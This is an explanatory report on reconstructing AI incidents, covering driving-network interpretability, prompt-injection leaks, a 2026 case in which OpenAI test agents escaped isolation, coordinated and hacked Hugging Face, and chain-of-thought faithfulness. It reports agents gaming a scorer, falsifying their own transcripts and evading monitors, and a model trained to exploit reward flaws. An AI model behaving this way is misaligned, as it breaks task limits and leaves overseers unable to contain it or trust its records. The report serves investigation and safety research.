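The test recordings also have to come from different journeys from the training recordings, since neighbouring frames of the same journey look so alike that a probe can succeed by memorising them. For this reason, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, held back entire driving logs. They also deducted points if a classifier could work out from the same features which log a scene came from. Their probes predicted the car's speed, acceleration and route command, all of which the network receives as inputs, so detecting an unexpected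 hazard would probably be harder.

A single probe reading is weak evidence. Suppose the probe gives a positive result for 90 per cent of scenes with a cyclist and 5 per cent of scenes without. A positive result for the accident scene could be a false alarm set off by, say, a signpost. Investigators can check this by editing the cyclist out of the image. If the result stays positive, the probe was responding to something else. A negative result is harder to interpret because the network may have represented the cyclist in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

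Even reliable evidence that the network had detected a person doesn't show that the detection affected the brakes. The activations in question may have had no influence on braking, but a court could easily take the evidence to mean that the car ignored a known danger.

### Swapping activations

In an activation intervention, the investigator pauses the calculation, replaces some of the activations and lets the network finish. The replacements often come from a second run in which the system behaved correctly.

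Suppose the braking command was 0.1 in the accident, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.9 when investigators reran the network with the cyclist in better light. They copy one group of activations from the better-lit run into the accident run, and the command rises to 0.7. This restores (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75 per cent, of the missing braking. It is strong evidence that the poor light caused the failure largely by changing those activations.

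Testing thousands of activations one by one takes a long time. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore first estimate each activation's effect on the output by multiplying its gradient by its distance from its average value, which is quick but approximate. They then set the activations with the largest estimated effects to their averages, one at a time, and measure how the output changes.

Single activations are also hard to interpret because the same one may respond to several unrelated things, such as wet roads and lorries. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activations into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They name each feature after what appears in the scenes where it is most active. A feature that is strongest when a vehicle is ahead is named "car ahead", though the name is only an interpretation.

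Interventions have pitfalls too. The swap may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal driving, and the network may then behave in ways that don't help explain the accident. As in other counterfactual tests, a part of the network may look unimportant because another part can do the same job. Copying an entire layer usually restores the braking but doesn't show which information in the layer mattered.

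### Used and unused data in driving networks

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to end-to-end driving. Motzkus and Bernhard examined two research networks, GTRS and iPad, that score many possible paths and choose the best. They inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring step.

In one scene, the GTRS network chose a path straight ahead while a feature for the yellow road markings at left turns was highly active. The feature counted against that path, but an investigator who looked only at which features were active might have assumed that the markings supported the decision.

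They also found that the iPad network did not use the images it takes from a backward-facing camera. Removing the images did not change the network's features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient between its prediction and that camera. They suggest the network didn't need the camera to do well on its training data. If a car with such a network changed lanes into the path of a faster vehicle, the images might show that vehicle clearly even though the network had never learned to use them. Investigators would still need to repeat the test on the recording of the accident, because a camera that makes no difference in ordinary scenes might matter in a rare one.

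Some networks use data for the wrong purpose. In GTRS, a "car ahead" feature affected the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at red lights. A network that uses this association might be less reliable when its car is the first to reach the light. The score is also at its maximum when the scene has no traffic light, so if the network misses a red light altogether, a heat map for that score may have nothing to highlight.

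Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to have a bad influence on several scores. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

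Because this is an intervention, it is direct evidence that these features changed the network's choices. It also shows that the features had favoured progress over safety, a trade-off nobody wrote down. But the figures are averages over a test set, so they can't show that the features caused any particular collision. Inserting the autoencoder also lowered the network's score from 0.524 to 0.496. Investigators who use an autoencoder are therefore examining a slightly different network from the one that drove the car, and should check that it still reproduces the accident.

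In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a simpler network that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and the planned route (left, right or straight on). They ran 9,000 images through it, each with six combinations of route and motion, to see what made the internal features vary. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation, and for another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and the recent motion.

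These shares depend on which combinations the researchers tried, and they describe the features, not the car's path. Still, they suggest that a network can take much of its information from sources other than the camera. The study also found groups of features that matched the planned route in 98.3 per cent of scenes, but the network had received the route as an input, which makes the match less impressive.

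Image edits gave more direct evidence. When the researchers turned a green light red and changed nothing else, the network's plan switched from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign to another scene shortened the planned path. The network plainly used the visual information in these examples.

For the features that responded most to such edits, the study then compared how much each feature changed when a red light, stop sign or pedestrian appeared with how much the car braked when the researchers strengthened that feature by hand. The direction matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one measurement explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues describe this as a positive but moderate relationship. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a poor guide for investigators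 to whether that feature makes the car brake.

The tests also used recorded scenes, in which the network's choices did not affect what happened next. Flaws in the edited images may have influenced some of the results.

### Attribution graphs for language models

A language model passes information through many layers for every token it writes. An attribution graph is a diagram of the main steps between the prompt and one chosen token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

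The researchers first trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate part of the original model's calculation. For each prompt, they added corrections for its errors and copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

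When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated the ones for "California". The model then answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step was real and affected the answer.

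An example closer to an accident investigation involved a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to disclose this. One feature related to these flaws was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat with an assistant, but in only one of the 100 when the same text appeared without that formatting.

This model tended to end its answers with irrelevant advice. After a list of law schools, 42 per cent of 50 sampled continuations told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and 56 per cent encouraged them to vote. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the scoring flaws, these figures fell to 6 and 0 per cent. Similar experiments could help the developer of the fraudulent investment assistant find out what made it recommend the product.

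But similar behaviour can have different causes. The model also recommended chocolate in soup, but the same features played only a small part in that recommendation. Most of the effect came from what seemed to be a direct tendency to add chocolate to recipes. An investigator who had explained the voting advice would have been wrong to assume that the same explanation applied to the soup.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own estimate of something they say is difficult to quantify. They chose successful cases for publication, and even in those they found only a small part of what the model was doing. An investigator has to explain the incident she was given, so she can't move on to another prompt when a graph makes no sense, as a researcher can. The published examples are also mostly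 short, whereas an agent may have read hundreds of pages before it did something harmful.

A method that succeeds one time in four would still be useful if investigators treated its graphs as a source of hypotheses. They would have to test those hypotheses on the original model, because the graph describes the replacement model. Some of these tests are less independent than they look, since the procedure guarantees certain effects inside the model. The researchers therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important check.

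### Tracing a failure to the training data

The methods so far concern one decision, but investigators may also want to know why a network tends to fail in a certain way. Influence functions are used to trace such a tendency to particular training examples. They estimate how the network's error in the accident would have changed if one example had counted slightly more or less in training.

Suppose a model learns how long to wait before braking by averaging four recorded drivers, who waited 1, 1, 1 and 5 seconds. It waits 2 seconds. An influence function estimates the effect of removing a driver by assuming that the model's wait changes linearly with that driver's weight in the average. It estimates that the slow driver adds (5 − 2) / 4, or 0.75 seconds, so it predicts that the model would wait 1.25 seconds without him. The model would actually wait 1 second. The estimate correctly identifies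 the slow driver as the most influential but understates his effect.

The errors can be far larger in a real network. It has millions or billions of weights that depend on each other, so researchers have to approximate the calculation. The estimate also assumes that training has settled on a stable best fit and that removing an example would change the weights only slightly. Either assumption may be wrong. The most convincing check is to remove the suspicious examples, retrain the network and measure whether the failure becomes rarer. Investigators would need to do this several times, because training runs can differ by chance.

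Suppose the highest-ranked examples are 300 recordings of drivers who passed cyclists beside parked vans without slowing down, and retraining without them halves the failures. That would be good evidence of where the tendency came from. It would not prove that the recordings caused this particular collision, because the retrained network would still fail half as often as before.

An influence function can rank only the examples in the training data, so its ranking would not make it obvious if the data contained no cyclists beside vans. Schneider and Breitinger suggest the simpler strategy of searching the training data for examples related to the incident and for examples that look out of place. Such a search can reveal a gap, and an investigator can explain the result to a court without mathematics.

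Dehghantanha and Homayoun list influence functions and probes among the techniques available to investigators with white-box access. But they note that researchers usually design interpretability methods to explain a model's general behavior, rather than to preserve evidence and reconstruct a specific incident. An investigator who uses these methods would therefore need to document the settings and keep the intermediate results.

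### The case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. Her main objection is that a separate explanation can't match the black box completely, because if it did, people could use it as the model. An explanation that matches 90 per cent of the decisions is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and people may not know which ones.

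Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She argues that there is often little or no difference for tabular data with meaningful variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. A few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predict rearrest about as well. An investigator could read the reason for a decision directly from such rules and would not need most of the methods described here.

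The most common reply is that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones, as Krishna and colleagues note. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data, and a person can check these comparisons. The classifiers can identify bird species quite well, but driving is a much harder task, and a ban on black boxes in cars might cause more deaths than it prevented if the interpretable systems drove worse.

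Other replies defend the use of imperfect explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that an explanation can help doctors even if it doesn't reproduce the model's exact reasoning. That may be true for a doctor who can order another test, but an investigator establishing the cause of a death needs to hold explanations to a higher standard.

Bordt and colleagues largely share Rudin's concern. They write that if society is unwilling to give the developer any discretion, the only solution is to forbid black boxes and use interpretable or otherwise constrained models. But they warn that this may impede innovation, and they know of no research on how well interpretable models work when the developer has an interest in misleading people. A company can still choose an interpretable model's variables and training data to suit itself.

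Rudin's objection is a serious problem for LIME, which approximates the network with a simpler model, and for attribution graphs that have not been tested on the original network. It matters less when investigators intervene on the real network, because they measure its output instead of imitating it.

Developers can make part of a network easier to inspect without making all of it interpretable. The driving model GTRS calculates separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and progress, whereas scoring in another model, iPad, focuses on the overall result. Motzkus and Bernhard found GTRS easier to analyse because of its separate scores. If a car logged such scores for the path it chose, investigators could at least tell whether it had rated the path as safe or had chosen it to make better progress despite rating it as a collision risk.

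## How are incidents caused by language-model agents reconstructed?

A car's crash data usually covers seconds, but a language-model agent may work for days and take thousands of actions before anyone notices the harm. The mistake that caused the harm can be much earlier in the record. An agent that deletes a customer database on Thursday may have misread a file name on Tuesday and saved the error in its notes.

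Much of an agent's work happens on computers run by other companies, whose tools it uses to search the web, send email and buy things. A web page that misled the agent may have changed by the time an investigator looks at it. When several agents work together, one may act on another's false report.

As with the fraudulent investment assistant, the developer and the company that deploys the agent each hold part of the evidence. The developer's part often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The tool provider holds the record of what the tool did. Most of what a language model receives and produces is text, so a complete log would show investigators what information the model had. Unlike investigators of car accidents, they could read it without the manufacturer's software.

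### What an agent leaves behind

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. A 2026 forensic study of it, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise, sorts the evidence into five classes. If such an agent paid a fraudulent invoice overnight, they might contain the following:

| Class | Possible evidence | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The invoice, and the agent's notes on earlier payments | What information the agent had |
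| Configuration | Its permission to use the bank account | What it was able to do |
| Execution | The payment command and the bank's reply | What it did |
| Model interaction | The text sent to the model and the model's answer | Where the decision to pay came from |
| Scheduling | A standing task to clear unpaid bills at 2 a.m. | Why it acted when nobody had asked |

The study examines one agent from the deployment side, without access to the model's internals. It treats the randomness of the model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction, though that randomness hardly affects the execution records.

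### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The framework borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error to the conditions and the organisation that made it likely.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. Even developers can find these factors hard to identify. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led its GPT-4o model to flatter users. The company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have together caused the flattery.

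Contextual factors are features of the particular case, such as a vague request, a false web page or a tool with wider access than the task needs.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles the task, and they can occur at four stages. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent adding payments to a website. It may overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that a subscription means repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). These labels describe visible faults and do not assume a humanlike mind.

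A cognitive error comes last in the chain of causes, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood the request" has mostly just described the failure. To go further, she needs different records for different causes:

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, change logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's requests, outside information, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
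| Chain of thought, outputs and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact version and settings, access for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Public incident databases contain few of these records because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to keep complete logs for an initial period, and to keep them longer if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents that handle money or can access people's accounts. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage.

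Logs can miss the state of a tool. If an agent uses a browser, screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after use.

### A leaked salary file

Suppose an AI office assistant has access to a company's email and documents. An employee asks it to summarise her morning's email, and a salary file ends up at an outside address. One of the emails contained hidden instructions to send the file, a technique known as prompt injection. An investigator would naturally suspect that email first, but there are other possible causes, and several may have acted together.

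| Possible cause | Type | Record that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asked for the file to be sent | Contextual | Her exact request |
| The assistant obeyed the hidden text | Contextual | The full text the model received, with the time of each action |
| The filter for malicious text failed | System | The filter's own log |
| The standing instructions told it to carry out requests in emails | System | The instructions in force that morning |
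| A recent update made the model easier to mislead | System | The change log, and reruns of both versions |
| The model took the hidden text for the employee's request | Cognitive (understanding) | The chain of thought |
| The model identified the text as suspicious and complied anyway | Cognitive (decision-making) | The chain of thought |

When an assistant leaks a file and investigators suspect hidden text in an email, they first check the times. If the assistant sent the file at 9:02 and opened the email at 9:05, the email can't be the cause. If the order fits, investigators can rerun the task with and without the hidden text. Suppose the file leaks in 31 of 50 runs with the text and in none of 50 without it. The text clearly makes a leak more likely, but the 19 runs without a leak show that it doesn't always cause one.

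Investigators can use the filter's log to distinguish two failures that look identical from outside. If the filter never ran, the scaffolding needs repair, but if it ran and passed the email, the filter needs to recognise such text better. Investigators should also find out why an assistant that summarises mail was able to send salary files to strangers, since narrower permissions would have prevented the leak whatever the model did.

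The chain of thought is the only evidence that bears directly on the last two causes in the table, and how far it can be trusted is a separate problem. Ezell and colleagues lacked the evidence they needed when they examined EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described the vulnerability but not the logs or the defences, so they could not determine whether Copilot had failed to recognise the commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied.

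### Finding the decisive step

The leak involved one agent and a short task. For longer records, researchers have tried using language models to find the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, meaning the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

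The best method tested named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Giving the model the whole log at once was better for naming the agent, while going through it step by step was better for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

A method from later in 2025, called Abduct, Act, Predict, got better results by imitating a counterfactual test. It prompts the model to explain why an agent might have made an error, describe what the agent should have done, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the step where the error occurred in about 47 per cent of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29 per cent of those from hand-built ones. Newer models may well do better. But the model only predicts what would have happened, so investigators should treat its answer as a suggestion and, where they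 can, rerun the task from that step with the correction.

The benchmark also assumes that one step was decisive. If one agent copies a wrong figure and a second fails to check it, correcting either mistake would save the task. Under the benchmark's definition, the first mistake counts as decisive only because it came first, although an investigator might reasonably care more about the missing check.

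### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

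The main public sources are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both released on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI and Hugging Face first had to establish that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents, which at first seemed unconnected to the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion, and that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.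 These matches are strong evidence because they came from records the two companies kept separately.

In May, one of OpenAI's teams observed agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run with such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

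The delay also affected the evidence. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI moved the board to a new copy of its hosting software, which did not contain the earlier messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old copy's storage, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### What the outsiders could examine

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did in what order, and whether they concealed it. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. (According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the period began only on 7 July.)

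The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The reconstruction drew on two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought.

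OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how it had trained the main model. METR says no other cuts were important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

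A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The comparison is fair, since the NTSB can subpoena records and publish its findings without a manufacturer's approval, while the METR team depended on what OpenAI was willing to collect. The team proposed a broader set of data in early August. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because the rest would take substantial time to assemble, but it supplied a much fuller set for the third visit.

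### Checking for missing evidence

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI then ran a larger test and estimated that the selected transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

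OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it had searched for every agent that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages, locating the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for another six. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90 per cent because many have gaps.

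A sample of 100 roughly supports these figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 94.6 to almost 100 per cent for 99 successes, and from about 86 to 97 per cent for 93. But the test can't measure how much the agents communicated elsewhere, because all the sampled messages came from the same board. A separate search of the transcripts suggested that a small minority of the relevant messages went through other channels.

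The investigators learned from the larger set that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

The transcripts did not record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent looked up the time, assuming that it worked at a steady pace in between. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to show when the attack began. They are less reliable for showing which of two agents discovered something first, and METR says that wrong times may explain why some discoveries seemed to go unnoticed.

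### Agents that altered their records

A language-model agent can make its own transcript misleading, whereas investigators of a car crash can usually assume that the car did not edit its log. In at least 96 of the transcripts here, or about 7 per cent, an agent had disguised its actions so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. An early search for deception missed all of these cases.

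All the disguised actions that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. METR did not find more ambitious falsification but can't rule it out, since a successful disguise would be hard to detect. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive the test's automated scorer, which they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Many agents also edited log files they could reach. This didn't affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those separately. Keeping logs out of an agent's reach is therefore useful, but it doesn't help if the agent alters the information before it is logged. Investigators can check for this by, for example, comparing a transcript with the logs of the outside service that received the command.

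### When the suspect helps to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The other agents under investigation ran on an internal research model. The reading agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attempts to deceive or warn people, and rated each example. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

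The investigators checked samples but often had to rely on the model's judgement. The model overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, which the investigators asked to review the case, played down the behaviour because other agents had approved it.

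METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident it would have noticed. The poor results on Who&When are another reason to treat the counts as estimates. A model from another developer could have repeated some of the analysis as a check, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to show its transcripts to a competitor's system. Without AI, the investigators could not have covered this much material in six days.

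### What remained unknown

The contextual factors are fairly clear. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and shared software gave them a way to communicate.

The system factors are much less certain. OpenAI says that it trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that agents had access to an earlier, unintended message board during part of this training. Either might explain why the agents cooperated so readily. METR could not test this because the training was outside the agreed scope. It also could not run the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers had no access.

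METR had recommended a broader inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

The reconstruction also had smaller gaps. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know which. It therefore can't say whether the agents would have found a way to cheat the test.

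The two reports mostly agree, but they are not independent of each other. METR's data came from OpenAI, and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The reports differ on some details. For example, METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

### Why the agents attacked

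The accounts differ most on the agents' motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. METR, however, concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

To reach this conclusion, METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. They could assign several motives to each:

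| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30 per cent. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and it notes that an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn how the scorer worked.

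The agents' earlier behaviour supports METR's view. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They kept searching because they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject an answer obtained this way, so stolen answers would have been of little use. Still, 89 agents showed an interest in solutions or other attempts, so the earlier accounts were probably incomplete rather than wrong. The evidence that the scorer was the main motive comes largely from the agents' chains of thought.

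## Is a model's written reasoning evidence of why it acted?

A model's chain of thought is only another output of the model, and factors absent from it can still influence what the model does. This is true even when the text appears to state a motive, as when some agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that they wanted to deceive a scorer and then tried to.

A language model's chain of thought is part of its input when it chooses an action, so the text can help cause that action. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model generates a likely answer from whatever is still in the conversation. That answer can't have caused the action, and it may not match the computation that led to it.

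*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test of this weakness. The researchers inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought telling it to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Albert Einstein. The inserted reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or mild (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). The inserted reasoning changed the answers, but the models did not disclose this. An investigator who asked such a model why Einstein was missing would probably have got the wrong explanation.

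A chain of thought is faithful if it states the factors that changed the output. Researchers distinguish this from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to detect a property of the model's behaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for example, studies only whether the text contains enough evidence for detection. A chain of thought that contains a plan to delete a file is useful to someone watching for deletions even if it omits the reason, but an investigator explaining the deletion also needs the reason.

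### The hint experiment

To measure faithfulness, researchers need cases where they already know what changed the output. They usually create them like this:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
3. If the answer changes to B, they count the hint as having influenced it.
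4. They check whether the chain of thought presents the hint as a reason. If not, they count it as unfaithful.

The third step is imperfect because answers also change by chance. With four options, about one in three random changes would land on the hinted answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early research on this question. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could be influenced by features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, yet never mention them in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested two newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought, which omitted the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

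Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint and on how Young counted:

| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, by a judge model (%) | Acknowledged, by keywords and then a panel of models (%) |
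|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The judge model had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the second method required only a matching keyword. The models therefore seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without treating his opinion as a reason. Investigators should make the same distinction, because an agent mentioning an email in its reasoning doesn't show that the email led to the action.

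The models acknowledged rule-breaking hints more often than social ones. Cornish and Rogers, whose study Young summarises, found a similar pattern on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is somewhat encouraging for investigators, though an influence that looks innocent can also cause an accident.

These rates are hard to apply to a real incident. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different judge.

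The final answer is an even poorer record. In Young's tests, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer. An injured person who has only a chat transcript may therefore lack the chain of thought, which is the more useful text.

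### Influences that arrive through tools

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's message. Agents also get information from emails, documents and web pages, and they may be less likely to mention its influence in their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The clue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It either stated the preference directly or required the model to infer it from raw material, such as browser history.

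All 15 models recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the clue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The share of cases in which a model followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came through a tool. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models, but in four of those, this was mostly because they began to leave out more about the user's messages.

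The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to identify tailored answers from eight of the models. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the conversation and answer raised the score by at most 0.019. The test concerned opinions rather than harmful actions, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, but it resembles an agent incident more closely than an exam question does.

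Subtle influences can be harder to detect in a model's written reasoning than secret orders. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared giving a model information in a casual aside with directly instructing it to act on the same information and hide that it had done so. In two of four settings, the detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower for the aside, probably because a model with orders to hide something tends to write about the orders. Realistic additions to the model's standing instructions, of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias, lowered the detection rate to as little as 5 per cent while the influence remained. An investigator should therefore read those instructions before drawing conclusions from a chain of thought that shows no sign of influence.

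### Testing a recorded chain of thought

If investigators can still run the model, they can alter its recorded reasoning and check whether the action changes. The simplest test is to cut the text short and make the model act at once. Suppose an agent deleted a folder of customer records after writing four sentences: the disk is nearly full, this folder is the largest, nobody has opened it for a year, so I will delete it. The investigators measure how likely the deletion is after each sentence:

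| Reasoning kept | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Sentence 1 | 0.10 |
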